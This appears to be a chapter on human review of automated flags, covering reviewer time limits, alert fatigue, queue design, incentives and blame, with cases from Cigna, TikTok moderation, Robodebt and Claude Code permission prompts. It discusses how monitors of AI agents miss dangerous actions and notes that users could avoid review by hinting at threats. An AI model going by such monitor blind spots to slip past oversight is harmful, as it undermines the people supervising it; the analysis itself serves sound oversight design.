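A manager who worries about rubber-stamping might require every reviewer to override at least 5% of flags. In the queue with 95% precision, a reviewer could meet that target by dismissing every twentieth flag unread. For every 1,000 flags, the reviewer would dismiss two or three false ones and about 48 real threats. The log would look better, even though the results would be worse than if the reviewer had approved every flag.

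Pressure to keep the override rate low is probably more common than pressure to raise it, since a high rate can embarrass the team that built the detector. Reviewers may respond by confirming doubtful flags, by recording a confirmation and then taking no action, or by leaving difficult cases for colleagues.

The detector team can also change the override rate. If it raises the threshold for flagging, precision usually improves and reviewers have fewer false flags to dismiss. The override rate falls, but more of the dangerous conversations go unflagged. A manager who sees only the falling rate may credit better review or a better classifier when the company is catching fewer threats.

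Targets for seeded tests are harder to cheat, but reviewers can learn to recognise the test cases. An invented account may have no history, for example, or staff may warn each other about a familiar plot. The company can detect this by comparing test results with ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer confirms 98% of correct test flags and dismisses 90% of false ones. If 95% of flags in ordinary work are correct, the same reviewer would be expected to override about 6.4% of all those flags. If the reviewer overrides almost none, either the 95% estimate is wrong or the reviewer is reading only the tests carefully.

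## Time per case and the size of the queue

Decision times can sometimes be used to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who decides at random, which override rates cannot. Nobody can weigh a sixty-message conversation in two seconds, for example. Review time also depends on how many reviewers a company employs for the flags its detector raises, which the company controls directly.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

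In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) software compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justified it. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many claims they had processed. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average of about 1.2 seconds per claim.

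If reading a file takes five minutes, an average this low means the doctors read at most one file in 250, even if they spent no time on the rest.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is just software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It said the software pays most of these claims automatically, the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and, because the review happens after treatment, nobody goes without care. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors approved denials after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

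The case of one patient, Nick van Terheyden, suggests that Cigna's denials left reviewers more to judge than hash matches do, although Cigna's account makes the two sound alike. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. Extra time improves a review only if the reviewer has more to read. The evidence in this case was in the medical record, so a doctor who spent five minutes looking at the billing codes would still have missed it.

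Patients are suing Cigna in California and Connecticut. In March 2025 the California judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken the state's unfair competition law to proceed. One plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and *Joint Stipulation* (2026) names two who remain. Under the schedule proposed in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court has set the trial for November 2027, so the 1.2-second figure remains reported and disputed.

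### How long content moderators get

Content moderation is much closer to safety review, since algorithms or users have flagged much of what moderators see. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven current and former TikTok workers in London. Moderators described a target of 1,000 videos a day, which later became 172 an hour, or 21 seconds each. They had to watch every video in full, mostly at double speed, so a 42-second video took up all 21 seconds and left no time to think about it.

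Reports from other countries give similar times. A TikTok moderator in Colombia told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) that the daily target was 900 videos, with about 15 seconds to view each. An American lawsuit covered by Michigan Public (2022) alleged a limit of 25 seconds. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. The moderators typically had 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each.

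The lowest figures come from the labour-rights group Equidem, which interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in three countries, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*. In Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, workers in Colombia and Kenya reported 7 to 12 seconds per case and 700 to 1,000 cases per shift. Even at 12 seconds each, 1,000 cases take only three hours and twenty minutes, which is less than a working day, so the workers probably had other duties or were describing their fastest work.

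These times all come from workers, plaintiffs or a union-backed report, not from company logs. The samples are small, and people with complaints may be more likely to give interviews. Still, in independent accounts from several countries, the time per case is well under half a minute.

Moderators adapt to such limits in ways that affect the outcome. Chatterjee watched some of them work via screen sharing and found that they handled quick items first and left the complex ones, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). On some platforms they were more likely to remove a post than to make it less visible, because removing it took two steps and reducing its visibility took four. A safety team has the same problem if reviewers can dismiss a flag with one click but must fill out a form to escalate it.

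Conversations also take longer to read than most videos take to watch. Suppose the sixty-odd messages from the man who lost his warehouse job average 50 words each. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 12 minutes to read them all. In 20 seconds, the reviewer could read the flagged message and most of one other, but almost certainly wouldn't reach the crime novel.

### Reviewers, flags and seconds

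The average time available for a flag follows from three numbers.

time per flag = reviewers × working hours / flags

Suppose the 10 million conversations in the background example are one day's traffic. The detector raises about 10,900 flags, which take about 910 hours to review at five minutes each. That requires roughly 150 reviewers working six hours each. To review flags seven days a week with staff who work five, a company would need to employ about 210.

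A company with only 20 reviewers has 120 hours of review time, or about 40 seconds per flag. Anyone who knows the size of the team and the queue can do this calculation, so a regulator could check a claim of careful review without reading private conversations.

With a 40-second average, the reviewers could close nine out of ten flags after ten seconds each and spend five minutes on the tenth. This works only if they can recognise within ten seconds which flag needs the longer look, and a veiled threat can easily seem harmless in that time.

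The company can also give its reviewers more time per case by raising the detector's threshold. The next table keeps the team at 20 and adds three invented thresholds to the one in the background example.

| Threshold | Dangerous conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Time per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 30 | 49,995 | 8 seconds |
| Background example | 900 | 100 | 9,999 | 40 seconds |
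| High | 700 | 300 | 2,000 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Very high | 500 | 500 | 500 | 7 minutes 12 seconds |

The detector misses the fewest dangerous conversations at the low threshold, only 30, but reviewers then have eight seconds per flagged conversation to find the other 970 among 50 times as many harmless ones.

Whether a higher threshold helps depends on how much accuracy reviewers lose when they hurry. If they uphold 90% of the true flags when they have 2 minutes 40 seconds for each, they would act on 630 dangerous conversations at the high threshold. To match that in 40 seconds per flag, they would have to uphold 70% of the 900 true flags in the longer queue. If they would uphold fewer, the company stops more threats with the higher threshold. The company can measure how accurate reviewers are at each speed by timing them on seeded test cases.

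### Alert fatigue

Cigna's doctors reportedly approved whatever the software had marked. When most alarms are false, people tend to make the opposite mistake and dismiss them by habit, a problem called alert fatigue.

Much of the research concerns hospital software that warns doctors when a new prescription may interact with another drug. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The overall rate is not a measure of fatigue, because a doctor can have a good reason to override a warning. The rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the studies examined what happened to patients.

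The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings are also hard to interpret. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings in 2020. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor said they would follow the warning's advice. Some probably meant it, and others may have picked the first plausible reason on a menu.

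*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four significant ones per admission. An override rate of 92% would not show whether staff had caught all four or missed all four. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

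Some evidence suggests that alert volume itself makes people less attentive. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. Neither result proves that alert volume caused these differences, because the sickest patients trigger the most alerts and may also give doctors the best reasons to override them.

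Computer security teams have even fewer true alarms to find. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports roughly 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and close to 1,000 for the largest, though some reports give figures above 10,000. At 1,000 alerts a day and a rate of 0.01%, an analyst team would see one alert from a real attack every ten days.

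Analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, skimming for those the software rates as severe, and relying too heavily on its severity scores. Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A chatbot user who knows that reviewers read only explicit threats could similarly avoid review by hinting at a threat.

### Permission requests from a coding agent

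Many programmers now face a similar stream of requests from AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Approving a request lets the action go ahead, as dismissing a safety flag would.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they were willing to disagree with it. However, plans appear less often than permission requests, and a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because it is dangerous.

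Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate could be close to correct. Anthropic therefore in effect ran a seeded test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers' performance also declined over the session, from blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but the testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 requests.

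Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Programmers also answer permission requests in the middle of other work, while a safety reviewer's only job is to review. The 13.6% therefore shows what can happen in a long run of harmless cases, but it is a poor estimate of how many true flags a safety team would dismiss.

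Many users had gone further and stopped reviewing some or all commands. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written standing rules to approve certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Like the security analysts' suppression rules, these settings reduce the work of reviewing but also remove the protection that review provides.

### What each remedy gives up

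A company with 20 reviewers has to either hire 130 more or choose which flags get less attention. The table compares five policies for the queue in the background example.

| Policy for 20 reviewers | Flags read per day | Time per flag | Dangerous conversations a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 10,900 | 40 seconds | 900 |
| Cap of 12 flags an hour, taken at random | 1,440 | 5 minutes | about 120 |
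| Read only the highest scores | 2,700 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 700 |
| Let a second model sort the flags | 1,270 | 5 minutes 40 seconds | 800 |
| Read a random tenth | 1,090 | 6 minutes 36 seconds | about 90 |

A workload cap gives reviewers time to read each flag and limits their exposure to harmful material. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, trade unions call for strict limits on that exposure and no productivity targets for the worst material. But a cap leaves about 9,460 flags a day unread. If the software closes them, about 780 dangerous conversations go unexamined. If it penalises the users instead, about 8,680 harmless people lose their accounts without a review. Avoiding both outcomes requires more staff or fewer flags as well as a cap.

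To put the worst cases first, a review queue needs to rank flags by both the severity of the possible harm and the detector's estimate of how likely it is. A flag with a 5% chance of being a planned shooting deserves attention before one with a 90% chance of being an insult. If the software that sorts flags into tiers misjudges a veiled threat and puts it in the bottom tier, the flag may never reach a person, even though the detector caught it.

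A second model can read each flagged conversation more thoroughly than the first detector and pass on only the flags that still look dangerous. Anthropic published figures for a design like this in the classifier that now checks its coding agent. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a second stage that reasoned about everything the first had blocked, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

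The fourth row of the table assumes that a second model would have the same proportional effect on safety flags. It would remove about 95% of the false flags and 11% of the true ones, leaving 470 false and 800 true. Precision would rise from 8% to 63%, and the 20 reviewers would have more than five minutes per flag. This is the best result in the table, but 100 more dangerous conversations would never reach a reviewer.

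That estimate is uncertain and somewhat optimistic. Anthropic measured the 17% on only 52 real cases, all of them actions by a coding agent, and conversations may be harder to judge. Reviewers may also accept a flag more readily if they know that two models have agreed on it. Ndichu and colleagues found many technically sophisticated systems for sorting security alerts, but comparatively little evidence that they keep working in real operations. The hospital research has a similar gap, since only single-site studies have shown that tiered alerts, compulsory reasons for overrides and machine-learning filters are feasible.

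Some of the hospital filters learn how an individual doctor responds and hide the alerts that doctor usually dismisses. A safety team should avoid that design, because the filter would learn the reviewer's mistakes too.

Random sampling provides the least protection. If reviewers read a tenth of the flags, they would see about 90 of the 900 dangerous conversations, and the software would decide the other 810. Review usually comes after the software's decision, so even in sampled cases, a user may already have lost an account or a victim may already have been hurt. Sampling works well for measurement, however. By carefully reviewing 1,090 flags, the company could estimate the detector's precision to within about two percentage points. It could also sample the flags that a second model removed, which is the only way to learn whether that model is discarding real threats.

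### How long a case may wait

None of these figures includes the time a flag spends in the queue before anyone opens it. A company can give reviewers plenty of time to read each flag and still act too late. If 20 reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and the company discards nothing, they clear 1,440 a day while 10,900 arrive. After a week, about 66,000 flags are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 46 days.

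A team with enough staff for the average day can still fall behind. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series (2026)* argues that sudden surges in security alerts, not the usual volume, cause the most serious failures. Suppose a safety team can clear 11,500 flags a day and 10,900 usually arrive. If a news event doubles the number of flags for one day, 10,300 are left over. The team can clear only 600 of these a day on top of the usual flags, so the backlog lasts about 17 days. Managers who want it gone sooner will be tempted to cut the time reviewers spend reading each flag.

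Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, built a mathematical model in which a harmful post does more damage the longer it stays up and the number of reviewers is limited. Platforms typically send a post to review if its score falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng show that fixed thresholds waste review capacity because they admit too many posts when the queue is full and too few when it is short.

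For each new post, their alternative compares the expected harm if the software decides alone with the delay the post would impose on the rest of the queue. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post goes to a reviewer only if the expected harm, suitably weighted, is larger than the delay. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

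The model assumes that reviewers always judge correctly whether a post is harmful, so it cannot represent mistakes made in a hurry. It also treats harm as building up with each view, which fits a viral post better than a threat. A person planning an attack may do no harm for three days and then all of it at once, so a safety team cannot treat a three-day wait as three times as bad as a one-day wait.

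Deadlines for urgent cases address this by letting some flags jump the queue. Suppose the detector marks 2% of flags as urgent, about 218 a day or nine an hour, and each needs ten minutes. That is enough work for one and a half people at any moment, so two must be on duty around the clock. If each reviewer works six hours a day, this takes eight of the 20 reviewers. The other twelve have about 24 seconds for each remaining flag to keep up.

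The rule should also specify what has to happen before the deadline. If a reviewer must close an urgent case within an hour, a case that waits 55 minutes gets five minutes of attention. If the reviewer only has to open it within an hour, the deadline limits the wait but not the reading time. Time-critical work can worsen automation bias, according to a 2017 study by Cummings cited by the EDPS, so a deadline for the decision may make reviewers more likely to accept the detector's result.

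A company could instead suspend every flagged account until someone reads the case. In the background example, this would lock out eleven harmless users for every dangerous one while their cases wait in the queue. It would also do little to stop a user who has already finished planning and no longer needs the chatbot.

Average waiting times can hide the worst delays. The moderators in India who took the quick items first would have lowered their average wait while the complex cases sat untouched. A safety team should therefore report both the longest waits and the average for each tier. It should also record when a reviewer opened a case as well as when they closed it.

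## How targets, managers and blame shape review

Reviewers who have time to read a case may still uphold a flag they believe is wrong if disagreeing would cause them more trouble. Investigations of welfare systems in Poland and Australia show how employers create that situation. Welfare offices differ from AI companies in many ways, so neither case shows how often safety reviewers give in to such pressure. But the methods managers used to discourage disagreement would work in almost any workplace.

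### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person and recorded their responses from a fixed set of answers. According to GISWatch, each entry scored 0 to 8 points, and the algorithm used these points to assign a profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

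Counsellors had the authority to change the profile. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Yet *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it. Automation bias cannot fully explain their reluctance, because they did not trust the algorithm's output.

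The EDPS reports that counsellors had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An auditor who read only the regulations would have seen that counsellors in those offices had the legal power to override, but not that their managers restricted its use.

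Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, who used interviews, documents and statistics, also found that some counsellors who disagreed with the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. Like VioGén officers, counsellors entered the answers that the algorithm scored, so they could have chosen answers that led to a better profile. The unemployed person would have had trouble noticing. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes a ministry recommendation that counsellors hide the questionnaire and its answer choices to stop people from gaming the result.

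When a manager discourages overrides, staff may keep correcting some of a system's mistakes in secret, which hides the evidence of those mistakes from the manager. This helps only the people whose counsellors know the workaround, and everyone else gets the profile the algorithm assigned. Similarly, a safety reviewer who confirms a false flag but takes no action hides the detector's mistake.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how staff oversee an algorithm. If that is right, a course on automation bias would not have helped a counsellor whose manager had forbidden overrides.

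### Robodebt and the missing reviewers

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their income. It began with pilots in 2015. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with annual income data from the tax office. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a full year, and calculated a debt from the average. The government stopped this method, which was central to the scheme, in November 2019.

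This method often gave the wrong answer because the law based payments on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when they received benefits. Averaging would give them an income of $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no work, and might show a debt they did not owe.

The EDPS presents Robodebt as a failure of motivation. It says staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override them, but performance targets led many to process the notices without proper review. The royal commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, gave a different account of the first online phase in its July 2023 report.

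Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The online system introduced in 2016 was meant to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. Its designers deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

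By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. Most of these cases were never supposed to have a reviewer, so motivating reviewers better could not have helped. The EDPS's description therefore does not fit this phase.

It fits other phases better, though still imperfectly. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond. In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the department's minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commission found that he wanted partly to improve the system and partly to repair its public image, but was not open to any significant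 change in the method.

The department still used averaging for roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. Its own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated manually, though some of the differences may have been small. A reviewer who was free to calculate each debt properly would therefore have changed nearly all of them. Reviewers who had to accept averaging could only confirm that the system had done it correctly, even though the method itself was wrong.

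The EDPS may also have overestimated what staff knew and could do. The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that a former employee, Mr Baker, told the commission that staff had received no training in reviewing averaged decisions. Centrelink is the agency that pays Australian benefits. A parliamentary report reproduced by Barnold Law (2022) describes a case in which staff could not override the automated process for a disability pensioner with a brain injury.

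An AI company could repeat the mistake of 2017 by adding reviewers to a detector whose rule is wrong. For example, if the policy treats every detailed description of a murder as a threat, a reviewer who is only allowed to check whether the description is detailed will ban crime writers. The company would need to let reviewers report that the rule is wrong, and someone with authority over the rule would have to respond.

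### Targets and objections inside Robodebt

The pressure on staff began with the federal budget. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the income-matching scheme. According to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022), Karen Harfield, a senior compliance official, told the commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions.

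In *Robodebt royal commission Centrelink worker bombshell*, Mr Simpson, a former compliance officer, recalls a spreadsheet that ranked officers by the number of calls they made and debts they raised. Some former contract workers said team leaders wanted at least 15 debts a week and effectively fired people who missed their targets. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* reports that the department denied setting weekly debt targets. Both accounts could be true if team leaders set targets that the department had not formally approved.

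A target for debts raised is worse than a target for cases closed. An officer who has to close 15 cases may hurry, but finding that someone owes nothing counts as much as finding a debt. If only debts count, an officer who correctly drops a case has spent time on it and is no closer to the target. Similarly, measuring a safety team by the accounts it bans is worse than measuring it by the flags it closes.

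Staff did notice the errors. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and later with two directors. She wrote that the department was asking staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns, the commission found. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times.

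Other staff gave similar evidence. Simpson said managers told officers it was not their role to question policy. Baker said senior figures answered each concern by insisting the system was working as intended. In The QLDR's *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*, social worker Taren Preston described senior employees' response as "so sad, too bad". She also remembered that, before the scheme began, compliance officers took extreme care over the exact amount of each debt, which suggests that the change in working methods mattered more than the character of staff.

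Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the government over mistreatment that she alleges followed her objections (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). The commission warned against assuming that the employees who gave evidence spoke for all staff, and people who objected were probably more likely to come forward. Their evidence can show that managers dismissed serious warnings, but not what share of officers kept quiet or never saw a problem.

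The targets did not produce the savings either. The government budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion over the scheme's life, but the commission estimated actual savings of $406 million against costs of $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. Counting debts measured how much staff had processed, but not whether people owed the money. Safety teams could make the same mistake by reporting bans as threats prevented.

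The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that managers have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff, and that senior staff spend some time in frontline work. A safety manager could do this by reviewing ordinary flags for a few days each quarter under the same time limits as other reviewers.

### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

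A payoff table can show how strongly the fear of blame discourages overrides. It lists how bad each outcome is for the reviewer personally, in invented units.

| | The flag is correct | The flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer upholds it | 0 | 2 (managers blame the detector) |
| Reviewer dismisses it | 21 (managers blame the reviewer) | 1 (an unwelcome override) |

A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag receives a penalty of 20 units in blame. Every dismissal, right or wrong, also carries a one-unit penalty because it displeases a manager whose figures depend on upheld flags. Compulsory paperwork for overrides would have the same effect.

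Suppose a reviewer reads the conversation about the warehouse, finds the crime novel and concludes that the chance of a real threat is 10%. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units for upholding the flag and 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3 units for dismissing it. The reviewer is therefore better off upholding the flag, even though they think it is probably false.

More generally, let p be the chance that the flag is correct, a the cost of wrongly upholding a flag, b the cost of wrongly dismissing one and c the extra cost of any dismissal. A reviewer who considers only these costs will dismiss the flag when

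p < (a − c) / (a + b)

With the costs above, the limit is 4.5%. If c is larger than a, the reviewer will never dismiss a flag, even one that is certainly false. The next table shows what happens when a company changes the costs.

| Arrangement | a | b | c | Reviewer dismisses flags with a chance of being correct below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 2 | 20 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Wrongly upheld flags count as much as wrong dismissals | 20 | 20 | 1 | 47.5% |
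| Honest mistakes in overrides bring no reprisal | 2 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Reviewers report outside the unit whose figures they affect | 2 | 20 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Protection and an outside manager, with both kinds of mistake counted equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |

A company has to find wrongly upheld flags, through audits or seeded test cases, before it can count them. Heavy penalties for both wrongly upholding and wrongly dismissing flags would also frighten reviewers, who might then leave difficult cases to colleagues. Protecting honest overrides moves the limit less but avoids that problem. A new reporting line achieves little by itself in this example because the reviewer still fears being blamed for a wrong dismissal.

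A 50% threshold does not suit every kind of flag. If missing a real threat does 20 times as much harm as penalising a harmless user, a reviewer should dismiss a flag only when its chance of being correct is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The reviewer's original incentives produce almost exactly that threshold. But they would also lead the reviewer to uphold doubtful flags for spam or insults, where a mistaken ban may do more harm than a missed offence. The company should set the standard of evidence according to the harm at stake and make sure reviewers can follow it without harming their own interests.

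Penalties can also favour dismissal. Suppose a reviewer incurs a penalty of 1 for escalating any flag, because specialists charge their time to the reviewer's department, and a further 2 if the flag is a false alarm. Wrongly dismissing a flag carries a penalty of 20 if discovered, but only one in 50 wrong dismissals is, so the expected penalty is 0.4. A reviewer minimising their expected penalty would dismiss even a threat they were certain was real.

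The company could get reviewers to escalate more flags without finding more scrupulous people. If the reviewer reported to a manager who did not pay for the specialists, the one-unit cost would disappear, and the reviewer would escalate any flag with more than an 83% chance of being correct. If the company also audited a random tenth of all dismissals and caught every error in that sample, the threshold would fall to about 46%.

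Real reviewers are less calculating than those in the model. Many care about the people involved, and Taylor kept objecting although she had little to gain. But the model's basic assumption has some experimental support. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Robodebt suggests that reporting lines can also affect people much more senior than a reviewer. The commission concluded that the department's chief lawyer failed to recommend independent legal advice because she knew executives did not want to hear it. It recommended that the government's own law office, which is outside the department, sit on the panel that selects chief lawyers.

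Independent reviewers are of little use without the power to change decisions. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. An outside safety board that could only comment on bans and referrals would have the same weakness.

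### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest person protects the system and the company that designed it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

The EDPS quotes a passage by Elish about an Air France crash. She argues that people perform badly when they must take over from a machine at the last minute in an emergency. An employer that gives someone this role makes human error likely and puts that person in a position to be blamed for it.

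A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why an investigation should look beyond the operator's mistake. An Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show. Federal investigators found that the driver was too distracted to react in time, and that Uber's design had not adequately ensured that she kept watch. Someone who read only the first finding would conclude that Uber needed a better driver, and might put the next one in the same position.

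A safety reviewer can easily be blamed for a mistake that the company's own decisions helped cause. Suppose a company gives reviewers 40 seconds and a short excerpt for each case, and one of them dismisses a conversation in which the user is planning an attack. The log records the reviewer's name and the time of the click, but probably not the decision to hire 20 reviewers instead of 150. The company can truthfully say that a person reviewed the case, which draws attention away from the conditions it created.

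The main objection to Elish's argument is that people who cannot be blamed have less reason to be careful. The payoff model supports this objection, because complete immunity would encourage nominal review. If neither kind of mistake had consequences for the reviewer, only the inconvenience of an override would remain, and a reviewer who considered nothing else would uphold every flag.

Robodebt also gives some support to the objection, though mainly for senior staff. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports that a 2024 inquiry found no single person was accountable for the scheme and that many individual failures added up to systemic problems. Some senior people had delegated unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff, then used this to explain why the department had paid too little attention to the risks.

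Companies should hold people responsible for what they could control, in line with the conditions for moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues set out. A reviewer who had ten minutes and the full conversation but closed the case without reading it has no excuse. The manager who set the quota should answer for it, and whoever chose the detector's threshold should answer for the size of the queue. To make this possible, a company has to record decisions about quotas and thresholds as carefully as it records reviewers' decisions on cases.

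The system can still be unfair when frontline staff face consequences much sooner than the people in charge. Robodebt's frontline staff risked a bad ranking or the loss of a contract within weeks, while investigations of the people in charge took years. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, the royal commission could refer only current public servants to the conduct inquiry because only they could face a sanction. The royal commission recommended changing the law to cover former department heads as well.

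In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in events from 2015 to 2018. It did not refer either for prosecution (NACC, 2026). A reviewer deciding whether to object today is unlikely to be much reassured by the possibility of a finding against their manager eight years later.

### Contracts, pay and disturbing material

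Employment terms affect how much a reviewer can lose by disagreeing. A permanent employee who misses a target may get a poor appraisal, while a contractor may lose their income. In the payoff model, b and c are higher for the contractor, who will therefore uphold more flags that they believe are false.

Jobs on Robodebt became less secure as the scheme grew. The government had expected almost all reviews to take place online, but it had to provide staff to speak to people by phone. It did not want more permanent public servants, so from 2018 the department brought in workers through labour-hire companies. The head of the department told the royal commission about difficulties with this arrangement. Some employees, as well as contractors, felt ill-prepared to help people who spoke of suicide.

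Online platforms often outsource moderation too. The EDPS reported in 2025 that subcontractors frequently provide poor working conditions, and that moderators often review violent images and child abuse material without counselling. Workers whose contracts are about to end find it especially hard to resist strict time targets like those Gebrekidan's interviewees described in London.

Pay can have a similar effect. Suppose a company pays reviewers by the case, and a typical case takes one minute. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes reading the whole warehouse conversation gives up the pay for 11 other cases. Hourly pay removes that loss unless a quota restores it. The EDPS recommends fair wages, stable contracts and healthy working hours as the basis for effective oversight.

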